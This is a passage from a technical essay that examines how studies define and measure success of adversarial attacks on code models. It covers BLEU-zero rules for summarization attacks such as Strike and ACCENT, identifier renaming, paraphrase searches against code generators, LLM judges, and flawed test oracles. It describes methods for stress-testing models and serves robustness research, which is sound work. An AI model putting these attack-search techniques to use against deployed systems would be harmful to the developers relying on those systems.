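Du and colleagues take a score of 0 to mean that the summary doesn't match the reference at all. They also write that MHM made the models produce summaries "completely irrelevant" to their original outputs, although the rule doesn't compare the new summary with the old one. Duan and colleagues describe the zero as a loss of four-word overlap with the reference. The two descriptions differ because a summary can share many words with the reference without sharing four in a row. Which of them a score of 0 indicates depends on the smoothing.

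Without smoothing, a BLEU score is zero if any of its n-gram precisions is zero. Any shared run of four tokens contains shared runs of three, two and one, so the unsmoothed score is zero exactly when the two texts have no run of four tokens in common.

A common form of smoothing adds one to the number of matches $m_n$ and to the number of runs $t_n$ for every length above one:

$$p_n = \frac{m_n + 1}{t_n + 1} \quad \text{for } n = 2, 3, 4, \qquad p_1 = \frac{m_1}{t_1}.$$

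With this smoothing, the precisions for longer runs of words can never be zero. Only $p_1$ can be zero, so a smoothed score of 0 requires that the summary and the reference share no words, not even "the".

Take the reference "returns the largest value in the list" again, and suppose the model writes "return the largest element of a list". This is a correct summary. Three of its seven words match ("the", "largest" and "list"), because BLEU treats "return" and "returns" as different words. One of the six word pairs matches, "the largest", and no longer run does. Both texts have seven words, so there is no brevity penalty. Without smoothing,

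$$100 \cdot \left(\tfrac{3}{7} \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} \cdot \tfrac{0}{5} \cdot \tfrac{0}{4}\right)^{1/4} = 0,$$

and with add-one smoothing,

$$100 \cdot \left(\tfrac{3}{7} \cdot \tfrac{2}{7} \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} \cdot \tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 25.$$

An attack that led the model to write this sentence would succeed under the unsmoothed rule but fail under the smoothed one. A score of 25 is good, since none of the models in these studies averaged more than about 20 on unaltered CodeSearchNet functions. Correcting "return" to "returns" raises the smoothed score to 36 but leaves the unsmoothed score at 0.

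The next table adds three more summaries of the same function.

| Summary | Correct? | Shared words | BLEU-4, unsmoothed | BLEU-4, add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return the largest element of a list | Yes | the, largest, list | 0 | 25 |
| finds maximum element | Yes | None | 0 | 0 |
| deletes the temporary file | No | the | 0 | 15 |
| opens a socket connection | No | None | 0 | 0 |

Without smoothing, all four count as successful attacks, although two of the summaries are correct. With smoothing, two count, one of which is correct. "Deletes the temporary file" has nothing to do with the function, but it doesn't count as a success with smoothing because it contains the word "the". Smoothing makes the rule stricter, but the rule still doesn't test whether the summary is correct. The incorrect summary "returns the smallest value in the list" doesn't count as a success under either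 version, since it scores 49 without smoothing and 59 with it.

An attack can also easily satisfy the unsmoothed rule when the starting score is high. Suppose the model writes "gets the largest value in the array" before the attack, with an unsmoothed score of 61, and "gets the largest element in the array" after it. Because of that one synonym, the summary no longer shares any four-word sequence with the reference, so its score drops to 0. The smoothed score drops from 67 to 30, which is still well above the cut-off.

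BLEU can also give a perfect summary a score of zero if the summary is very short. If the reference is "sorts the list" and the model writes exactly that, there are no four-word sequences to count, so the 4-gram precision is 0/0. If the software sets this value to zero, the summary scores 0. With add-one smoothing, the fraction becomes 1/1 and the summary scores 100.

### Which BLEU the studies used

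None of the three papers names its BLEU script or mentions smoothing. All three teams released code, but it is still unclear which script produced each study's zeros. According to its documentation, *ISSTA22-CodeStudy*, the code for Zeng and colleagues' paper, includes parts of CodeXGLUE, a Microsoft benchmark for code models, and the attacks are in a separate repository. The documentation doesn't establish which BLEU script the study used.

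Duan and colleagues describe a score of 0 as a loss of four-word overlap, which is accurate only without smoothing. Du and colleagues write that the 4 in BLEU-4 means that the metric matches runs of four words. This leaves out the shorter runs it also matches, but it implies that a summary scoring 0 shares no run of four words with the reference. Such a summary could still share shorter runs, which contradicts their statement that it doesn't match the reference at all.

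Zeng and colleagues' averages also suggest that they used BLEU without smoothing. In the table above, a four-word summary that shares only "the" with the reference has a smoothed score of 15. If summaries with any word in common typically scored at least that much, an average of 0.41 for GraphCodeBERT would mean that fewer than 3 in 100 shared any word with their references. That would be surprising, because so many comments contain "the" or "a". It seems more likely that almost none shared a run of four words. The inference isn't certain, because a very long or very short summary can have a smoothed score far below 15 even when it shares a word with the reference.

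Smoothing also affects which inputs are eligible, since Duan and colleagues exclude functions whose summary already scores 0. Du and colleagues say that they skip inputs the model classifies incorrectly, but they don't explain what counts as incorrect for a summary. If they kept summaries that already scored 0, each would count as a success, so StyleTransfer's success rate of 6.71% against CodeGPT would mean that at least 93% of CodeGPT's original summaries scored above 0. Without smoothing, each of those would have to share a run of four words with its reference. A ten-word summary that shares one such run with a ten-word reference scores at least 26, but CodeGPT's average was 15.36. So Du and colleagues probably either excluded the zeros or used a smoothed score.

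### Is zero a good cut-off?

Researchers can't adjust a cut-off of zero to improve their results. Readers also know the final score of each successful attack, whereas with Jha and Reddy's success rates they have to guess how far the score fell. The rule also takes little work to apply, which matters because Strike needed about 155 queries per function against CodeBERT and 241 against CodeGPT, and no human could judge that many summaries for thousands of functions.

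In Du and colleagues' results, CodeGPT had the lowest average score before the attacks, 15.36, and also the lowest average success rate, 38.28%. CodeBERT had the highest of both, 18.75 and 63.41%. Counting a score of zero as success could still make weak models look fragile, since their scores start closer to zero, and three models are too few to rule this effect out.

Duan and colleagues' main defense of the rule is that it allows direct comparison with earlier attacks. This is a good reason to report the figure, but the comparison is valid only if the earlier studies computed BLEU in the same way. If one study smooths its scores and another doesn't, "return the largest element of a list" counts as a failed attack in the first and a successful one in the second.

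The rule also excludes any drop that stops short of zero. If a summary's score falls from 90 to 10, the attack counts as a failure, even if the summary has become nonsense. An attack that only swaps in a harmless synonym counts as a success if the score falls from 61 to 0. The search stops at the first zero, so it will accept a correct paraphrase whenever it finds one before it finds an error, and trying more versions gives it more chances to do so.

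Duan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They call a BLEU score of zero a proxy for severe degradation and warn that it may not fully capture changes in meaning. They also note that the attack needs the reference summary, which someone attacking a deployed model wouldn't normally have, so they present Strike as a tool for testing models offline.

The retraining experiment gives a little more evidence of how meaningful the successes are. It trained the models further on examples from each attack, then tested them on a fixed set of Strike's successful alterations. The models trained on BeamAttack's examples averaged a BLEU score of 10.48 on this set, compared with 19.69 on unaltered functions. If Strike built the set by attacking the models before retraining, which the paper doesn't make clear, all of these inputs had scored 0 then. CodeGPT scored about the same whichever attack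 supplied the training examples (9.85 with Strike's own, 9.48 with BeamAttack's and 9.46 with ALERT's). Some of the recovery may therefore come from retraining of any kind, because a retrained model words its summaries a little differently, and Strike had selected inputs on which the old wording happened to miss the reference. Retraining on the original data alone would have tested this explanation, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

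Having people judge the summaries would be a more direct check. Duan and colleagues had twelve experienced programmers rate 330 pairs of original and altered code, 90 of them from the summarization task, for how natural the changes looked and how similar the two versions were. But the programmers didn't rate the summaries, so there is no estimate of how many summaries that scored 0 were wrong.

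## Success as a change in the meaning of a summary

An attack can also count as successful if the new summary misdescribes the code or is clearly less useful to a reader than the summary before the attack. A person or another model judges the new summary against the code instead of the reference summary. This criterion applies only to functions whose summary was accurate before the attack. It is close to what developers care about, but each summary has to be judged, and judges can disagree.

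### Errors of overlap scores

Overlap scores take less work to compute, but they can count a correct paraphrase as a successful attack, because it may score zero. They can also miss a reversal of meaning, such as when a model drops the word "not".

Suppose a method returns true when a user lacks permission to edit a page, and the reference is "returns true if the user is not allowed to edit the page". After an attack, the model writes the same sentence without "not". All 11 of its words occur in the reference, as do nine of the ten word pairs, seven of the nine triples and five of the eight runs of four. The summary is one word shorter than the reference, so there is a small brevity penalty:

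$$100 \cdot e^{1 - 12/11} \cdot \left(\tfrac{11}{11} \cdot \tfrac{9}{10} \cdot \tfrac{7}{9} \cdot \tfrac{5}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 74.$$

A developer who trusted this summary would lock out the permitted users and let in the others. But the attack counts as a failure under both the zero rule and a rule that requires the score to halve. If the summary matched the reference before the attack, the score fell by 26 points, so a cut-off in points would have to be 26 or lower for the attack to count as a success.

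A model's summary can be false despite a high BLEU score, as one of Zhou and colleagues' examples shows. A Java method deletes an instance of a class and, if it was the last one, removes the class from a list. The victim model's summary of the unaltered method matches the reference except that it has "first" in place of "last", so it is wrong about when the class is removed, yet its BLEU-4 score is about 87. After ACCENT renamed `deleteInstance` to `deleteInstances` and `idx` to `idx2`, the model wrote "is the class a specific method". Measured by BLEU, the attack ruined an almost perfect summary, but under the meaning criterion the method isn't eligible because the first summary was already false.

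### Scores and human ratings

Michel and colleagues compared scores with human ratings of the output of attacked models, but for translation rather than code summarization. They took 900 translations of attacked French sentences and 300 of unaltered ones, and paired each with its English reference. Two people rated how similar each pair was in meaning, from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning in two well-formed sentences). A third person decided when the two disagreed.

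The correlation with these ratings was 0.357 for BLEU, 0.478 for METEOR and 0.497 for chrF, which compares runs of characters, so it gives partial credit for "return" in place of "returns". The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that a score accounts for, is about 13% for BLEU and 25% for chrF. Even the best of the three is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular output has lost its meaning.

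It is hard to get even human raters to score code summaries consistently. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, first planned to use a dataset by Roy and colleagues, in which 226 developers made 6,253 evaluations of 2,292 summaries of Java methods. The developers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on conciseness, fluency and content adequacy (how fully it covers what the code does). But their agreement on content adequacy was only about 0.2 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Averages over many such ratings can still be informative, but a single summary's rating would depend heavily on the rater.

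Crupi and colleagues therefore collected their own ratings of 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions. Three of nine raters scored each summary, following written guidelines that defined each score. Their agreement on content adequacy was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The guidelines probably helped, although the raters and the summaries were also different. People seem able to apply a meaning criterion fairly consistently if they have clear instructions.

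Some evidence supports overlap scores. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, lists one study in which the trends in BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR agreed with human judgments. But an attack criterion has to work for individual summaries, and scores that follow the general trend can still be wrong about many of them.

Another option is to compare the summary with the code instead of with a reference summary. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo, 2023) proposes SIDE, which measures how well a summary fits the code's meaning. Such a measure doesn't depend on a reference comment that may be outdated, and it shouldn't penalize a correct paraphrase. It may still miss a dropped "not", since a sentence and its negation are about the same thing.

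### Language models as judges

A large language model (LLM) can also rate the summary. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) gives an LLM the code and the summary and asks for a rating, as it would ask a person. The method works with or without a reference summary. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), another review, several studies have found that LLM ratings of code summaries match human judgment more closely than traditional metrics do. One study in *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* reports correlations with human scores of between 0.590 and 0.839.

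A high correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings isn't enough for a success criterion. If the judge always gives one point more than a human would, the correlation is perfect. But if an attack counts as successful when the rating falls below 3, the judge will miss every summary that a human would rate 2. Krippendorff's α is stricter because it also counts differences in level as disagreement.

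Crupi and colleagues used α to compare five LLMs' ratings with the median of the three human ratings. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. The table shows its agreement with the humans next to the humans' agreement with one another.

| Quality | GPT-4-turbo and humans, Java | GPT-4-turbo and humans, Python | Among humans, Java | Among humans, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
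| Conciseness | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

GPT-4-turbo did best on content adequacy, the quality that matters most for a meaning criterion. Its agreement with human raters was 0.58 on Java and 0.63 on Python, compared with only 0.18 and 0.17 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The three CodeLlama models scored slightly below 0 on Java. When Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the same guidelines as the human raters, its agreement fell to 0.52 on Java and 0.55 on Python. These models are old, and newer ones may well be better judges.

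*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compares LLM judges with human experts on individual types of error. For errors such as missing details, the judges found most of the cases that the experts had marked, but also reported many that the experts had not. If an attack succeeds whenever the new summary is "clearly less useful", a judge like this would inflate the success rate.

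Misleading names could cause the opposite error. If an attack renames a function that finds the largest value to `find_smallest`, the victim model may write "returns the smallest value", and a judge that relies on the same name may accept that summary. Crupi and colleagues' summarization study used unaltered functions, so the agreement figures above don't cover this case.

Their experiment on judging code gives some reason to worry. They took 332 correct programs that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had judged correct, and rewrote each without changing its behavior. The edits were ones that attacks use, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, renaming a variable or adding dead code. GPT-4-turbo then judged 21% of the rewritten Java programs and 36% of the Python ones to be wrong. Chance may explain some of these reversals, since a judge that was right by luck the first time can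 be wrong the second. But nobody had selected the edits to mislead the judge, as an attacker would.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also finds that LLM judges of code give too much weight to features such as idiomatic names and descriptive comments, and too little to defects that can only be found by working out what the code will do. Judging a summary is a different task, but the judge must also work out what the code does when the names suggest something else.

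### Comparing the loss in the output with the loss in the input

An attack may change the meaning of the input as well as the output, so Michel and colleagues compare the two losses. Let $s_0$ be the similarity of the model's output to the reference before the attack, and $s_1$ the similarity after it. The relative loss in the output is

$$d_{tgt} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{s_1}{s_0}\right).$$

With $s_{src}$ for the similarity of the altered input to the original, the attack succeeds if

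$$s_{src} + d_{tgt} > 1,$$

that is, if the output has lost more of its meaning than the input, which has lost $1 - s_{src}$.

In one example, the attack swaps letters in three words of a French sentence. The chrF similarity between the original and altered inputs is 0.81. The translation shrinks to "de plus." and loses 0.84 of its score. The two values add up to 1.65, so the attack succeeds.

The input term can change which attack looks best. The next table gives average results for an LSTM that translates from French to English, when each attack replaced three words.

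| Replacement allowed | Input similarity | Output loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The attack that can use any word damages the output the most, but it also changes the input the most, and its average sum is just below 1. Swapping letters damages the output almost as much and leaves the input easier to recognize.

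The rule is only as reliable as its similarity measures. In Michel and colleagues' example of a failed attack, the model translated a French sentence as "This was in July 1969" before the attack and as "This is. in 1969" afterwards. The chrF loss is 0 even though the month is gone, because the reference begins with "This is" and the second translation gains about as much overlap there as it loses by dropping "July". A human rater would probably call the missing month a loss of key information.

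For code, input similarity is harder to measure than the output loss. ACCENT's formula uses Michel and colleagues' relative loss but replaces the input term with the share of altered functions that compile. Duan and colleagues report the similarity of the original and altered functions, measured on a neural model's internal representations of the code. In the summarization task, it averages 97.2% for Strike's changes, 97.3% for ALERT's and 98.4% for BeamAttack's. With these figures as $s_{src}$, a 3% loss in the output would be enough for success. The figures are too close to 1 to show whether a new name has changed what a reader would understand.

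### Whether a renamed function needs a new summary

Renaming is the most common edit in these attacks, but a function with new names may need a new summary. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a function `avg_velocity(distance, time)` that returns `distance/time`. If an attack renames it to `density(mass, volume)`, it returns `mass/volume`. The two functions do the same calculation, but Zhou and colleagues conclude that the renamed one should have a different comment and isn't a valid adversarial example.

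The reply is that renaming doesn't change what the code does. A summary should describe the code's behavior, so if renaming changes the summary, the model was relying on the names. This is convincing when the body of the function shows its purpose. A function that finds the largest value still does so when it is renamed `find_smallest`, so the summary "returns the smallest value" is false. The reply is less convincing for the velocity function. Only the names in its code distinguish a velocity from a density, so a careful human who read the renamed version would also write "computes the density".

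In Michel and colleagues' formula, the disagreement is about what $s_{src}$ should measure. If it measures behavior, it is 1 for any consistent renaming, and any fall in the output's score counts as a success. If it measures what a reader would understand, one could use their six-point scale and divide the rating by 5. A reader might rate the pair `avg_velocity(distance, time)` and `density(mass, volume)` as 0. Even a complete loss in the output then brings the sum of $s_{src}$ and the loss only to 1, so the attack can't succeed. If the attack changes only the function's name, to `density(distance, time)`, the parameters still suggest a velocity, so a reader might give a 3. If the model then writes "computes the density" and the output loses 0.9, the sum is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and the attack succeeds.

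The meaning criterion gives similar results if the judge checks whether the new summary is true of the altered code. "Computes the density" is true of `density(mass, volume)` but not of `density(distance, time)`. Meaningless names are a borderline case. If the attack renames the function to `f(a, b)` and the model writes "divides a by b", the summary is true but less useful than the original. The attack removed the informative names from the input, so it seems wrong to count the omission as the model's error.

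Zhou and colleagues address the objection by taking replacement names only from similar contexts. This excludes many unfair changes but probably not all, because opposites such as "min" and "max" often occur in similar contexts. In some of their examples, the new summary is hard to justify on any view. ACCENT renamed a method from `bytes` to `toBytes` and a variable in it from `output` to `rawOutput`. The model's summary changed from "get response as byte array" to "get explicitly number of bytes from byte array". The method still returns the array, and neither new name suggests a count.

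### What human raters have judged

Michel and colleagues had people rate both the altered inputs and the resulting outputs. In attack studies on code summarization, including those by Jha and Reddy and by Duan and colleagues, raters have mostly judged the altered code. Duan and colleagues' raters agreed fairly well (α = 0.679), but only about how small the edits were.

Zhou and colleagues did ask people to rate summaries, but they did so to compare training methods. Six graduate students rated summaries of 100 Java and 100 Python functions, with three students rating each summary. The summaries came from models with normal training, models retrained on adversarial examples, and models trained with some identifiers hidden ("masked training"). The Java summaries averaged 2.12 for informativeness with normal training and 3.35 with masked training, on a scale from 1 to 5.

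The paper doesn't state whether the models saw original or altered functions in this test. The large gap in the human ratings suggests that the functions were altered, because masked training changed BLEU scores much more on altered functions. On unaltered Java functions, the five models averaged 40.0 BLEU with masked training and 41.2 with normal training. On functions with two renamings, masked training raised the average from 18.5 to 30.7.

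If so, these ratings are the closest thing to a human estimate of the damage. For the normally trained models, 63% of the informativeness ratings on Java were "poor" or "very poor". This isn't a success rate, because the students didn't rate the same models' summaries of the unaltered functions, and some of those may have been poor too.

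## Success as generated code that fails its tests

A computer can run a generated program and check the results, whereas a person has to read a summary to decide whether it is wrong. Attacks on code generation can therefore be judged by the same rule as attacks on classifiers, with passing all the tests in place of the correct label. An attack succeeds if the program generated from the original prompt passes every test and the one generated from the altered prompt fails at least one.

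Tests don't cover everything an attacker might want. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) lists three goals for an attack on a code generator: functional errors, departures from the prompt, and security flaws. Ordinary tests can detect the first two, but only on the inputs they include.

### Changed text, changed behavior and lost correctness

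An altered prompt can change the text of the program, its behavior, or its test result from a pass to a fail. Suppose the prompt asks for the number of positive values in a list, and the model writes this function:

```python
def count_positive(values):
    return sum(1 for v in values if v > 0)
```

After someone rewords the prompt, the model writes this one:

```python
def count_positive(values):
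    total = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The text has changed, but both functions return the same number for every list. If the second function had `>=` in place of `>`, it would also count zeros. It would still pass a test on the list `[3, -1, 2]` but would fail one on `[0, 5]`.

The table shows four possible changes, assuming that the tests include a list with a zero.

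| Condition before | Condition after | Text | Behavior | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `v > 0`, in one line | `v > 0`, in a loop | Changed | Same | Passes both times |
| `v > 0` | `v >= 0` | Changed | Changed | Passes, then fails |
| `v >= 0` | `v > 0` | Changed | Changed | Fails, then passes |
| `v >= 0` | `v < 0` | Changed | Changed | Fails both times |

Only the second row shows a loss of correctness. A study that counts any change in behavior would also count the third row as a successful attack, even though the model corrected its mistake after the prompt changed.

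### Copilot and Codex

In the Copilot experiment by Mastropaolo and colleagues, paraphrasing changed the code for 408 methods but the test result for only 38. If identical code always gets the same test result, the other 370 changes did not affect whether the method passed.

Some of those 370 changes may still have made the code much worse. Only 98 methods passed with both descriptions, so at least 272 of the 370 failed both times, and a pass-or-fail rule can't detect when failing code gets worse. The changes were often large, too. In half of the 408 cases, turning one version into the other meant changing about 30% of the code's tokens or more.

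The generated text changed more often (46%) than it lost correctness (12.5%) because many different programs do the same thing, and because Copilot failed most of these tasks to begin with, which left only 112 methods eligible.

Mastropaolo and colleagues also report that rewording the description affected correctness in about 28% of cases. Of the 136 methods that passed their tests with at least one of the two descriptions, 38 passed with only one. This percentage measures how much the wording matters, but it isn't an attack success rate, because 24 of the 38 methods passed only with the new wording.

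Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, use a measure that counts only losses. They had Codex translate questions into database queries in SQL, and judged the queries by running them. Their robust accuracy is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{n}{r}$$

where $r$ is the number of altered questions whose original version Codex answered correctly, and $n$ is the number of these that it still answers correctly. The attack success rate is $1 - n/r$. Zhuo and colleagues also use standard accuracy, measured on the original questions, and perturbation accuracy, measured on all the altered ones.

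Copilot's standard accuracy was 112/892, or 12.6%, and its perturbation accuracy was 122/892, or 13.7%, so paraphrasing seems to have helped slightly. But its robust accuracy was 98/112, or 87.5%, which means it failed on 14 methods it had originally got right. Perturbation accuracy doesn't show these losses because gains on other methods offset them.

### Weak tests

A test oracle is the procedure that decides whether a program behaves correctly. For SQL, the oracle may compare the rows that two queries return. If nobody in the database earns exactly 50,000, a query for salaries above 50,000 returns the same rows as a query for salaries of at least 50,000, so the oracle would not detect an attack that changed the first query into the second.

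Weak tests also make some inputs eligible even though the model never solved the task. Suppose 60 of a model's programs pass their tests, but ten of them contain errors that the tests miss. An attack breaks ten of the 50 correct programs, and the tests detect six of these failures. The attack also makes three of the ten wrong programs fail a test. The reported success rate is then nine out of 60, or 15%, while the true rate is ten out of 50, or 20%. In other cases the reported rate could be too high, for example if the tests caught every new error and most of the wrong programs also began to fail.

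Mastropaolo and colleagues tried to avoid weak tests by choosing only methods whose tests run at least 75% of the statements, with an average of 96.1%. Even so, the Copilot method that shifts an atom's three-dimensional coordinates as well as its two-dimensional ones passed its tests. Coverage was measured on the developers' method, which has no code for three dimensions, so tests can run every line of it without including an atom that would reveal the difference.

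One remedy is to generate tests from both programs. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) does this for Java with EvoSuite, a tool that examines a program's code and creates tests that run as much of it as possible. Tests made from the first program can reveal behavior missing from the second, and tests made from the second can reveal behavior it adds. In the molecule example, tests made from Copilot's method would probably have included an atom with three-dimensional coordinates.

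Generated tests can also be too strict. Suppose a prompt asks for the largest value in a list and doesn't mention empty lists. One program stops with an error on an empty list and another returns nothing. Both are reasonable, but a generated test could report a difference. People who write tests usually know which inputs matter, whereas EvoSuite generates tests from the code alone.

### Distance to the first failure

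Paul and colleagues use these tests to ask how far a prompt has to move from the original before the model's program behaves differently. Their method works as follows for each task:

1. GloVe, a model that represents words as vectors based on which words occur together, supplies the nearest neighbors of each word in the prompt. The method replaces up to five words, each with one of its five nearest neighbors.
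2. A similarity measure sorts the resulting paraphrases by their distance from the original prompt.
3. The victim model writes a program from the original prompt and then from each paraphrase, starting with the nearest.
4. The search stops at the first paraphrase whose program gives a different result from the original program on any generated test.

If $P$ is the program from the original prompt $t$ and $P'$ the program from a paraphrase $x$, the model fails on $x$ when

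$$P(d) \neq P'(d) \quad \text{for some } d \in TS(P) \cup TS(P'),$$

where $TS$ is the set of tests generated from a program. The distance to failure is the distance from $t$ to the nearest $x$ on which the model fails. Paul and colleagues also record the distance to the last paraphrase before it. If the paraphrases lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35 and the model first fails on the third, the two values are 0.2 and 0.35. There is a gap because no paraphrase lies in between. Averaging each value over all tasks gives two robustness scores for the model.

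Measuring how much a prompt must change before the generated code fails its tests adds information that a success rate leaves out. Two models may both fail on 30% of altered prompts, even though one fails after one word is replaced with a synonym and the other fails only after the prompt has become hard to read.

It isn't entirely clear what Paul and colleagues compare the new program with. Their definition and algorithm both use the program the model generated from the original prompt. But when they defend their choice of tests, they refer to a "reference program", which elsewhere would mean the benchmark's own solution, and they describe the failures as incorrect programs. The definition and algorithm are probably the better guide. If so, the method measures whether the program's behavior changes, rather than whether it stops being correct. The first program doesn't have to be correct,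 so a paraphrase that leads the model to fix a mistake counts as a failure, and a program that stays wrong in the same way counts as robust.

One of their findings fits this reading. In some cases, the first program to fail was closer in edit distance to the benchmark's solution than the program just before it. These changes may have been corrections, although a program can move closer to the solution in form and still be wrong.

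The method may also miss the nearest failure. Paul and colleagues prove that it finds this failure if they generate every possible paraphrase up to its distance. If every word has five possible replacements, a 17-word prompt, about the average length for their textbook tasks, has 85 paraphrases with one replaced word and 3,400 with two. But they generated only 236 paraphrases per task on average, and never more than 1,770, so the true distances to failure could be shorter than the reported ones.

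### How many words it takes

Paul and colleagues tested four models (Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B) on 900 Java tasks. They conclude that a model starts to write incorrect programs after two or three words have changed, on average, and that it will most probably still write correct ones after smaller changes.

The number of words replaced at the first failure depends on how the search sorts the paraphrases. When the search sorted them by similarity in meaning, as rated by the neural model RoBERTa, the average was 2.0 to 2.7 words, depending on the victim model. When it sorted them by the number of changed words, the average was only 1.1 to 1.4. Since every paraphrase replaces at least one word, Codex's average of 1.42 under this second method means that at least 58% of its tasks must have failed with just one replacement. The same calculation for Llama 2, which averaged 1.09,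 gives at least 91%.

The search took about 14 queries per task, so the model's code usually passed the tests for several paraphrases before it failed for one. The result therefore doesn't show that most one-word changes cause failures. A developer who chooses a different word will probably get a program that behaves the same way, but an attacker who can try a dozen words will often find one that makes the code fail. Some of the counted failures may also be due to chance variation between runs.

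The ranking of the models also depends on the similarity measure. With RoBERTa as the measure, Gemini Pro was significantly more robust than the other three models, but sorting by the number of changed words showed no significant difference between any of the four.

All the models failed on paraphrases closer to the original prompt when the task was more complex, measured by the number of separate paths through the benchmark's solution. Complex tasks may well be harder to understand from an altered prompt. A complex program also has more places where two versions can differ, and the program generated from the original prompt is more likely to be wrong. A test that checks whether behavior changed can't distinguish between these explanations.

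All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the distances are a poor guide to current models. The method would still work on newer ones, but it is slow. Each query took about 350 seconds, including 320 to generate tests, so at 14 queries per task, one prompt takes over 80 minutes.

### Partial credit

If a program must pass every test to count as correct, one that fails a single test out of ten is scored the same as one that doesn't compile. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed separates the two. It could also show when an attack makes already failing code worse, such as when the number of tests passed falls from eight to two, a change that doesn't affect the score under the strict rule.

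Scoring a program by the share of tests it passes can give a useless program partial credit. If a function should decide whether a number is prime and half the tests use prime numbers, a function that always returns `True` scores 50%. The score also depends on the mix of tests. An attack that breaks only the handling of empty lists lowers the score by 10 percentage points if one test in ten uses an empty list, and by 50 points if half do.

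Paul and colleagues describe an even weaker rule in their account of a 2023 attack by Zhu and Zhang on GPT-2, an early language model. According to this account, the attack altered descriptions of Python problems until the new program's BLEU score against the program from the original description was sufficiently different. An altered description then counted as a success if its program passed at least one test. The attack had a success rate of 64.99% and changed an average of 1.8 words.

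Taken literally, this rule measures how often the model's code still at least partly works after the attack. Suppose the original program passes all ten of its tests. The attack succeeds if the new program passes anywhere from one to all ten, and fails only if it passes none. A more damaging attack would therefore have a lower success rate. An attacker may want altered programs that still partly work, since a developer is more likely to accept them, but then the rule should also require the program to fail at least one test. Paul and colleagues may also have reversed the definition in their summary. In either case, 64.99% shouldn't be compared with rates that count lost correctness.

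Partial credit may also explain some surprising results in *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025). The study used a language model to rewrite 100 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with tests for each problem. Each rewrite turns the problem into a story or a game, moves it to a new setting (an array of integers becomes a list of daily revenues), changes its examples, or adds distracting constraints. Another model, Claude-3.7-Sonnet, rated how well each rewrite preserved the problem's logic, from 1 to 10.

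Roh and colleagues report that several rewrites improved accuracy. Llama 3.1, for example, went from 19% on the original problems to 44.68% on the same problems rewritten as stories. But their results by difficulty don't support the 44.68% figure. The percentages imply 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, and Llama 3.1 solved 15, 2 and 5 of these as stories, for a total of 22 out of 100.

The table compares the reported averages for nine models with averages recalculated from the results by difficulty.

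| Rewrite | Logic preserved (1–10) | Reported accuracy | Recalculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Story | 8.89 | 75.6% | 58.7% |
| Game | 8.01 | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Changed examples | 6.71 | 75.2% | 57.2% |
| Distracting constraints | 3.82 | 64.6% | 46.7% |

The first row averages the models' scores on the original problems, and these scores agree with the results by difficulty. Three of the four rewrites appear to raise accuracy in the reported figures, but all four lower it in the recalculated figures.

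The reported figures for rewritten problems most likely count individual tests. A model that writes one program for each of 100 problems can't solve 44.68% of them, and Roh and colleagues' logs contain a separate result for each test. The apparent gains would then come from subtracting a strict pass rate from a score with partial credit.

The table omits the change of setting because four models' percentages by difficulty can't correspond to whole numbers of problems. For the other five models, changing the setting lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 30.2%, while distracting constraints lowered it to 36.8%. The change of setting still scored higher than distracting constraints for preserving the logic.

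### Prompts that ask for a different program

The largest fall in accuracy came from a rewrite that reverses the task, for example by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. It scored only 1.83 for preserving the logic. For eight of the models, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 10.0% (again recalculated from the results by difficulty). Much of this fall comes from an error in the test oracle, because many tests still checked for the answer to the original problem.

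In one problem, the program must count the passengers older than 60 from strings such as `7868190130M7522`, where the two digits after the letter are the passenger's age. In the reversed version, it must count passengers aged 60 or younger. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-14B and Gemini-2.5-Flash all wrote the correct condition, `age <= 60`. Their programs failed the test because they returned 1 for passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, while the expected output was 2. Qwen2.5-Coder kept `age > 60` and passed. By the usual criterion, the attack succeeded against the three models that followed the reversed prompt and failed against Qwen2.5-Coder.

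Claude-3.7-Sonnet solved the original problem, but its program for the game version read the age one character too far to the right, so it took the first passenger to be 52 instead of 75. The rewriting model was told to keep the technical details unchanged. If it did, the failure is a clear loss of correctness.

Roh and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the tests and write that the accuracies on reversed tasks don't reflect the models' real ability. They still conclude that the models can't reverse a task's logic. Some examples support this conclusion, since several models returned to the familiar problem or confused the steps of the new one, but the size of the drop in accuracy is not good evidence for it.

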